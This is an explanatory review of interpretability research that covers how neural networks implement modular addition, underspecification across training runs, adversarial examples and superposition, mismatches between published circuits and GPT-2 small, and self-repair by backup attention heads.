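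The Pizza averages the two vectors instead. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. The midpoint for 6 + 7, which also equals 1, is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195 degrees. All pairs that sum to 1 have midpoints on this same line through the center. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, the angle of 1, because 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30. A network can double the angle approximately by using absolute values. From a midpoint (x, y), it computes

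( |x| − |y| , (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 )

For 10 + 3, the result is (0.18, 0.09), which points at 27 degrees, closer to the angle for 1 than to the angle for any other number. The Pizza then scores the candidate answers the same way the Clock does.

If the number t has the angle wt, the scores for a candidate c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), approximately

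The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, the distance is zero, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint and a single Pizza gives them the same scores. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings and adding up the scores.

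### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a small change to each number's vector affects the scores. The effects are the same if the network only adds the vectors, but generally differ if it multiplies them. The second measure, distance irrelevance, is low when the right answer's score depends on the difference a − b, as it does in the Pizza algorithm. A network whose attention weights were fixed and equal had a symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while a standard transformer had 0.33 and 0.85.

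Zhong and colleagues also tested the networks with only one circle left in place. For the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula then explained 99 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 33 percent overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers.

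"The Clock and the Pizza" tests what favors each algorithm by training networks whose attention blends fixed and learned weights. More learned attention favored the Clock, probably because attention can multiply one input by another. More fixed attention favored the Pizza, since MLPs compute absolute values easily. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock, and one very wide network learned a Pizza even with fully learned attention.

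These two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions largely unexplained.

### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all the circular networks share an algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets one find a sum on a 12-hour clock from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 5 + 6, the remainder after division by 3 is 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainder after division by 4 is 3, so the answer must be 3, 7 or 11. Only 11 is in both lists.

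The theorem doesn't help directly with 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks do something looser, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on it, and several circles with different spacings single out one candidate. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the usual circle gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbors 0.87. A second circle, with consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart, gives those neighbors −0.87. Adding the two scores gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answer 1. McCracken and colleagues prove that, under a simplified model of the scores, the right answer is very likely to have a clear lead if the number of random circles is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. The number of circles in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

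McCracken and colleagues also replaced the neurons' values with fitted waves in a and b, and the networks remained accurate in most training settings. This supports the shared description, but the description deliberately omits details, and they accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could implement it.

A largely overlapping team disputes even that difference. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, start from the finding that first-layer neurons compute approximately cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where training sets the shifts φ and ψ. If the two shifts are equal, then

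cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

All the neurons for one circle then depend on just two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons for one circle in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the neurons' values, as in the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

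They have good evidence, from hundreds of trained networks, that the first layers look alike. They also show that neither of the original measures always separates the two designs. However, they measured a large difference in gradient symmetricity between networks with fixed and learned attention, and they found a few neurons in the standard transformers that respond to the sum of the two numbers in the way multiplication would produce. The two designs may therefore be less alike than their conclusion suggests.

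Another design in the same experiments differs more clearly. It has no attention and receives the two vectors side by side instead of added together. Its first layer keeps all four coordinates, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 remain distinct even though the two pairs have the same midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider both designs versions of one computation, because the midpoint can be calculated from the four coordinates. That is true at a coarse level of description, but the networks differ at a finer level, so neither implementation is necessary for correct modular addition.

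Researchers can also predict less from the coarse description. They can't tell from it that one network will fail at certain differences when only one circle is left and that another won't.

### Solutions selected by the learning rule

Networks can also differ in how many neurons they use for the same algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied how this depends on the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. They trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to add with a modulus of 31. To measure how widely a layer spreads its work, they took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed an effective number of neurons:

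(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + … + aₙ²)

When Sager and colleagues used a standard learning rule, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons, by a measure that counts four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 as two. They then rescaled the learning signal to be the same size for every neuron, and the number rose to 254. Every rule that led to generalization produced the same kind of circular computation, so the rule changed how widely the algorithm was spread across neurons but not the algorithm itself.

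Networks with the standard rule averaged 99.8 percent accuracy on pairs held out of training, and those with the modified rule averaged 97.6 percent. Changing the rule after a network had already learned to add gave a cleaner comparison. The computation then spread over more neurons with no change in test accuracy.

Networks that spread their computation across many neurons tolerated the deletion of neurons better. Those that concentrated it in fewer neurons learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by recruiting neurons they had hardly used. Networks that give the same answers can therefore respond differently to damage or further training. The size of the circuit that researchers extract by pruning also varied several-fold with the training setup.

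Networks trained with some other learning rules never generalized. They fitted all the training pairs but failed on the held-out ones, like the lookup table that returns a blank for any sum it hasn't stored.

### Equal test scores and different answers elsewhere

Modular addition with a modulus of 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible input pairs. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on 80 percent of them, tested on the rest and discarded every network that made a mistake in the test. The remaining Clock and Pizza networks are right on every pair, so there are no new inputs on which they could disagree. The experiment shows that different implementations can produce the same behavior across a whole task, but not what happens when a task has inputs beyond those tested.

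Language has no such complete table. In an early experiment, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence entails another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

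McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on five kinds of pair for which this shortcut is wrong. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
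|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every model was at least 93 percent accurate on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so a general reluctance to answer "entailment" can't explain this spread. The better models must have been using something besides shared words. But the spread appeared mainly in this group of examples. Nearly all the models did badly on other kinds of pairs designed to defeat shortcuts.

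Even on the ordinary test, where the models had similar scores, any two of them agreed on 93 percent of the labels on average. Comparing their individual answers would therefore have shown some differences that the scores did not.

McCoy and colleagues did not identify what differed inside the models. They suggested that training has many equally good end points, and that a model reaches one of them by chance. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later sorted the 100 models by whether a path of low error connects their weights. This gave almost the same two groups as sorting them by how well they handled the word-overlap examples. The result shows that the two groups differ systematically inside, but not what steps either group takes to reach its answers.

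D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. For example, suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is their sum. The formulas x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ then fit equally well. If a new case has x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, they give 4, 6 and 2.

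D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that affects every good model. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctors' judgment that the rest of the image might lack, so the most accurate model for those images had to use it. Retraining would reproduce that fault, whereas with underspecification a different random seed can produce a different fault.

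"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports experiments in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In each area, the researchers changed choices that left ordinary test performance the same, such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests on specially designed inputs. In every area, they found that models with the same ordinary test performance could behave differently on the stress tests, a problem the paper calls underspecification. The evidence is broad, but a stress test observes only outputs, so it can't show whether two models use different algorithms or the same algorithm with different settings.

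In a 2025 parentheses experiment by Li and colleagues, all 270 transformers were nearly perfect on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones, 66 scored zero because they accepted any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, even in an impossible order such as "())(". Of these 66 networks, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Two-layer networks were the most likely to learn the correct nesting rule, while width made no significant difference. The experiment classified networks by their answers, so two networks that both behave as if they count parentheses may still do the counting differently.

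## Searches for inputs on which an unchanged network fails

Stress tests like the one on 100 BERT models compare many networks on the same difficult inputs. Researchers can also search for inputs on which a single trained network fails. The best-known results are adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer although the right answer has not changed. For example, an altered photograph still shows a truck, but the network now classifies it as a car.

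Changing the input leaves the network's weights and operations the same, so retraining or a different random seed can't explain the failure. But as with networks run beyond their trained range, the wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the network still uses the steps that produced its right answers.

### Many small changes in one direction

Consider a network that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers "yes" if the result is positive:

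score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, such as the brightness values of a 100 × 100 image. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain image scores 2. If every brightness value changes by 0.05, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative, each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Together the changes lower the score by 5, from 2 to −3, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

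If each change went up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel. The score would typically move by 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, so a move of 2 would be 40 times the typical size. A tester who added random noise to the image would practically never see the failure.

Unlike the capped adder, this network has no cap, so we cannot describe it as taking a different branch on the altered image. It applies the same sum to both images, and only the combination of small changes is unusual.

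### Three explanations

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2015 that adversarial examples in real networks arise in much this way, because the networks, though not linear overall, are close enough to linear for many tiny effects to add up. This explains the size of the effect, but it doesn't predict which directions a particular network will be sensitive to.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that help predict the right answer but that people don't notice. A small change can then reverse such a pattern without altering anything a person would look at. They altered images to make them be classified wrongly, labeled each image with the intended wrong class, and trained a network on them. The network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns useful for recognizing real objects.

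A more recent explanation is that these failures come from interference between the features a network stores. A network often represents a feature, such as the presence of a wheel, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. It can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but the features then interfere with each other, as in an overfull Mamba-2 state. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small. An altered input can activate many features in combinations that ordinary data never contain.

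Suppose an input lists the evidence for three classes, and the network must name the class with the most. It stores the evidence in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and uses the same directions to read it. The scores for the first two classes are

score 1 = evidence 1 + 0.71 · evidence 3

score 2 = evidence 2 − 0.71 · evidence 3

With evidence of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.05 for the three classes, the first two scores are 0.54 and 0.56. The third class scores below zero, so the network correctly picks the second. If the evidence for the third class rises to 0.10, the first two scores become 0.57 and 0.53, and the network picks the first class although the second still has the most evidence. In three dimensions, the directions could all be at right angles, so evidence for the third class would not affect the other two scores.

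### Does superposition cause the failures?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested this explanation in toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. If most features are zero in each input, overlaps do little harm, so the network learns to store more features. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled superposition by varying the share of nonzero features from 100 percent down to 10 percent across 30 networks. They then altered each input by up to 10 percent of the average input's length, in a direction chosen to make the reconstruction worse.

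Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A weakness of the method is that changing how many features are active also changes the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the effect they found, since an input with fewer active features gives an attack fewer ways to affect the output.

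They also tested the causal link in the other direction by training the toy networks on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones, which is called adversarial training. This made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. However, the networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the total amount.

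The evidence from real image networks is weaker. Nobody has a complete list of the features in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition or measure it directly. Instead, they trained sparse autoencoders on the internal values of several ResNet18 image classifiers, which had received different strengths of adversarial training, or none. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is trained to reconstruct those values from a small number of features, which should be harder if the classifier uses more superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust classifiers' values more accurately.

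This result suggests that making an image network robust reduces its superposition, but it does not show that superposition made the network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis know of no change other than reduced superposition that would make reconstruction easier, but adversarial training might also do so by making the internal values vary along fewer directions. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the classifier's last stage from 126 to 351, as the superposition explanation predicts. A simpler attack barely changed the number.

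Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task like the three-class example, in which researchers can calculate the right answer after any change to the input. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. Networks with ten classes in five dimensions were 87 percent accurate under attack, while those with eight classes in two dimensions were 11 percent accurate. This is strong evidence that superposition can be enough to create adversarial examples.

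The attacks also closely followed the direction that Stevinson and colleagues had derived from the overlaps. This match is weaker evidence for their explanation, because in a linear network a gradient-based search finds that direction whether or not the features overlap.

Another of their experiments shows when two networks will fail on the same inputs. When the training data contained no correlations between classes, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and an attack designed for one fooled another only 5 percent of the time. When the correlations were strong, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

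Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on a dataset with ten classes and varied the number of dimensions just before the output. The attacks changed each color value by at most 2 out of 255 levels. The last column shows how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes' scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Dimensions | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation |
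|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The overlaps largely determined an attack's side effects in the two-dimensional networks but had little to do with them in the ten-dimensional ones, where attacks still succeeded. Under attack, the ten-dimensional networks kept about 15 percent of their originally correct answers, compared with about 20 percent for the two-dimensional ones. Overlap in this layer therefore influences what an attack looks like but can't be the main reason it works. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, since the experiment did not control it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and they expect other causes to matter too. The three explanations are compatible because small effects can add up through overlapping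 features, and some of those features may be patterns that people don't notice.

### Prompts designed from a known circuit

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 2 levels out of 255, so a search for failures in a language model has to add or replace whole tokens. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used their knowledge of a circuit to decide which words to add. They had studied how GPT-2 small does the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the prompt names Mary once and John twice and the right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that appears to discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated. Others use this signal to steer the final heads' attention away from "John", and the final heads copy the name they attend to.

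If the model works this way, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary to the middle of the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day." The right answer is still "Mary", because John is the one giving. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4 percent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

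As with the long carries in addition, the researchers predicted the failure from the mechanism before they observed it. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model on them. They noticed that the heads that normally respond to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary".

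Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examined this more closely with similar prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One of the heads that steer attention away from a repeated name gave about equal attention to the second "John" and the second "Mary". The heads that mattered on ordinary prompts also mattered on these. The model therefore seems to suppress repeated names as usual, even though one of them is the right answer on these prompts. This is good evidence that a familiar mechanism can do worse on a new kind of input. However, the measurements average over right and wrong answers, and the evidence would be stronger if they covered only the prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name.

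The model's failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Interpretability in the Wild* compares only the two names, so a prompt counts as a success if the model scores "Mary" above "John", even if another word, such as "the", scores highest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small answers 79.7 percent of the paper's IOI prompts correctly. Different scoring may explain much of the gap between the two papers' results, though the prompts may differ too.

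### When the circuit is wrong and the model is right

A model fails when it does its task badly, while a circuit fails when it does not match the model, which can happen even if the model's answer is right. To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a prompt but replace the contributions from outside the circuit with average values or values from another prompt. If the circuit includes everything the model needs for the task, the output should hardly change.

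Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit did better than the model on the prompts that repeat "Mary". They measured performance by how much the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John".

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| One extra sentence about Mary | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Two extra sentences about Mary | 1.23 | 3.17 |

A margin of 3.48 corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of "Mary", and a margin of 1.23 to odds of about 3 to 1. The circuit's margin stays high because the test cuts everything outside the circuit. The circuit includes connections that carry information about the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but it has none for a second "Mary", because ordinary prompts don't contain one. Information about the second "Mary" therefore doesn't reach these heads, and the circuit suppresses only "John". Anyone who used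 the circuit to predict the model's behavior would have missed the decline.

The opposite mismatch occurs on ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits perform worst. They tested the IOI circuit, one for completing "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and one for naming the next parameter in a Python function's description. For each circuit, they ran a million pairs of prompts. The circuit processed one prompt in each pair, and the other prompt supplied the values for the rest of the model.

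They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the circuit gives each possible next token the same probability as the model does. If the model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55 percent, and a divergence of 3.85 would mean a probability of 2 percent.

In a version of the test where both prompts in a pair mentioned the same place and object, the IOI circuit's divergence averaged 0.59 but exceeded 3.85 for one pair in a thousand. In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model's first choice was correctly "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob". In all ten of the worst cases listed for this version, the model chose the right name and the circuit chose the giver's.

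When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the place and object differ, the average divergence rose to 5.15, and in the worst cases the circuit often output "them". This test is harsher than the one used to find the circuit, but they consider it fair because the place and object have no role in the published account of the circuit. The result therefore suggests that something outside the circuit affects the model's answer.

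They suspect that some parts of the model become active only in romantic contexts, because prompts about a kiss or a necklace did especially badly. This is still a guess, since nobody has identified those parts and four of the ten worst cases in the harsher test involved a basketball.

The Python circuit also failed severely. In seven of its ten worst cases, the values for the rest of the model came from the same prompt, and the circuit tended to name a parameter from that prompt instead of the right one. The circuit for years did much better, and its first choice matched the model's even in its ten worst cases under the harsher test. Large mismatches on ordinary prompts are therefore not inevitable, but they can occur even when the average is good.

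### How common the failures are

A search looks for failures, so the ones it finds are poor evidence of how often failures happen otherwise. Stevinson and colleagues tested a larger image model on images it initially classified correctly. An attack made it misclassify every image, while random noise changed only 2 percent of its answers.

A random sample can be used to estimate how often a network fails, but only on inputs from the source that was sampled. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent pairs of prompts are enough to find, with 95 percent confidence, a level of divergence that at least 99 percent of pairs will not exceed. This guarantee covers new pairs made from the same templates. Their IOI templates included only eight objects that one person could give another, and they expect the circuits to match the model even less well on other kinds of prompt.

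Similarly, the 23.4 percent error rate on prompts that repeat both names comes from a set that researchers built to cause errors. The error rate in actual use depends on how often people write such prompts, which none of these experiments measured. It also depends on whether users want the model to fail, since those who do can send it a known failing prompt every time.

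## Ablation experiments on backup heads and self-repair

An ablation experiment removes part of the network and keeps the input fixed, unlike a search for failures, which changes only the input. If the model still gives the right answer, it can produce the same behavior without the part it normally uses.

The best-studied example is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, whose final heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Three of these heads do most of the copying, but when Wang and colleagues removed them, other heads took over much of it. Wang and colleagues listed eight of these "backup name movers", and the list has become a test case for later research.

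### Removing the name movers

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured the margin by which the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's. In the intact model the margin averages 2.57, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favor of the correct name. Removing the three main name movers lowers the margin by only 0.28, which leaves odds of about 10 to 1.

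| Heads removed | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads at once does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects added together. Someone who removed one head at a time would conclude that none of them matters much, because the remaining heads make up for most of each loss.

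To see where the compensation comes from, Gong and colleagues calculated each head's direct contribution, which is how much the vector it adds to the residual stream raises the margin.

| Heads | Direct contribution in the intact model | After removal of the main name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The removal takes away 2.52. The backups make up 1.11 of this, and the other 133 heads make up 1.17, because their combined effect no longer counts against the correct name. The backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation. The other heads include two negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit, but 1.17 is the total for all 133 heads, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from those two.

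### Self-repair in ordinary text

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found it when they removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They also found that later MLPs partly erase what earlier components contribute.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text and calculated

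self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output reduces that contribution to zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, but identified two factors that contribute to it.

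One cause of self-repair is the normalization step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, so the division leaves the other contributions slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, and removing a head that contributes 0.5 makes the remaining contributions 2 percent larger. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution in many layers.

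The other contributor to self-repair is a small number of neurons that normally offset part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head. In Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

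### Searching for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues treat backups as dormant components that become important only when the main ones fail. Their formal example is a network whose output is

q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 if the main pathway is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is the backup's output, normally 1. With the main pathway present, the output is 1 whatever b is, so the backup looks just like an irrelevant component. With the main pathway missing, the output equals b.

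Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore removes each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model that already lacks the main name movers. Each time, it measures how much the removal changes the logits of all possible next tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the intact model considers likely. The score is

growth = size of the effect without the main heads − size of the effect with them

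A head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.09 after the removal scores 0.08, while a head whose effect stays at 0.50 scores zero, however important it is. The score uses only the size of the effect, so it misses some kinds of repair. For example, a negative name mover may lower the correct name's logit less after the removal. This helps preserve the answer, but it doesn't raise the score because the head's effect has shrunk.

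Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the main name movers by this score. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best standard method for estimating a head's importance from the intact model alone reached 66.5 percent. When they removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure for this score fell to about 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

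The comparison favors the new method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made another list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. The method scored 0.983 on this list, which includes three of the original eight backups.

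Two simpler measurements on the intact model also identify the original backups. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes vary with those of the main name movers scored 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name scored 0.96. The backups are therefore recognizably active before any head is removed, even though removing one of them has little effect.

To test whether the heads' responses cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the main name movers and froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model. If the repair depends on changes in those outputs, the margin should fall further. It fell by 0.57 when they froze the original backups and by 0.90 when they froze the eight heads with the highest growth scores, only four of which were original backups. Freezing random heads lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

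The test confirms that the selected heads' responses help preserve the answer, but it does not show that those heads were dormant. Freezing a head that normally opposes the answer would also lower the margin, because its opposition would stay at full strength. One of the standard methods chose eight heads that included none of the original backups, yet freezing them lowered the margin by 1.36.

A broader test gave weaker results. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads, including the name movers, from the IOI circuit, one group at a time, and tested each removal with three prompt templates. In each of the twelve cases, they compared their score with the results of freezing individual heads. The two measures agreed in direction in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

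### Measuring the response at partial doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate after a removal already work against the main ones in the intact model. They say removal only releases this opposition and doesn't bring anything new into use.

They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite truth value and otherwise the same wording. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They changed the core's value in steps according to

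value = midpoint + λ · (original value − partner's value) / 2

The dose, λ, sets the core's value. At λ = 1 the core keeps its original value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the statement from its partner, and at −1 it has the partner's value. At each dose, they measured how much another component contributes to the right answer by replacing that component's value with its value from the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell.

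An ordinary ablation also corresponds to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. If a neuron's value is 3 on a statement and 1 on its partner, the formula gives 2 + λ, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. That goes beyond removing the signal (a dose of 0) or reversing it (a dose of −1). If the values are 11 and 9, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −10.

Ahmad and colleagues found that a component's contribution roughly follows a straight line between doses of 1 and −1, which they call an affine law:

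contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how the component responds to the core's signal, and "own" is what it contributes when that signal is absent. A counterweight is a component with a negative γ, and a relay is one with a positive γ. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B, which favors words such as "wrong", has an own contribution of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0 and +0.40 at a dose of −1. Removing the core's signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73, which looks like repair even though the contribution still counts against the right answer.

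Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favor or suppress words about truth and falsity, so this ratio may not hold for the models in general.

In each model, components had steeper slopes, in either direction, when what they read from the residual stream aligned more closely with what the core writes there (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This suggests that the couplings are part of the trained network, but this alignment predicted the components' effects in the intact model about equally well.

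They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. Adding a quadratic term cut the squared error to about one-sixth. The response is therefore smooth and close to straight, but the test doesn't show that it is exactly linear. At doses beyond −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

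Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the IOI circuit, where the partner prompt swaps the two names. They changed two of the three main name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. McDougall and colleagues had already found that head 10.7 lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, so it has less to suppress when the prediction is weaker. The third main name mover was also among the seven, so a main head can respond in the same way as a backup.

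Two of the other three heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also held the value of head 10.7 constant. Head 10.7 had been passing on the core's changes.

These results cover two tasks, each with a single answer position, and only ten heads in GPT-2 small. When the comparison values were chosen another way, all ten heads passed the test, so the count of seven depends partly on the method.

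### A switch or a slope

Measurements before and after removal can't distinguish a dormant head that becomes active from an active head that is normally suppressed. Backup head 10.6 directly contributes 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the main name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues give it as an example of a dormant head, but the same numbers fit a head that would always contribute 0.21 if the name movers' signal did not normally reduce its contribution by 0.14. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for this head, perhaps because they changed only two of the main heads and measured contributions differently.

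Even the formula for a perfectly dormant backup, q + (1 − q) · b, gives a gradual effect if q can take values between 0 and 1. Removing the backup has an effect of 1 − q, which rises in proportion to how much of the main pathway is missing, with no threshold at which the backup switches on.

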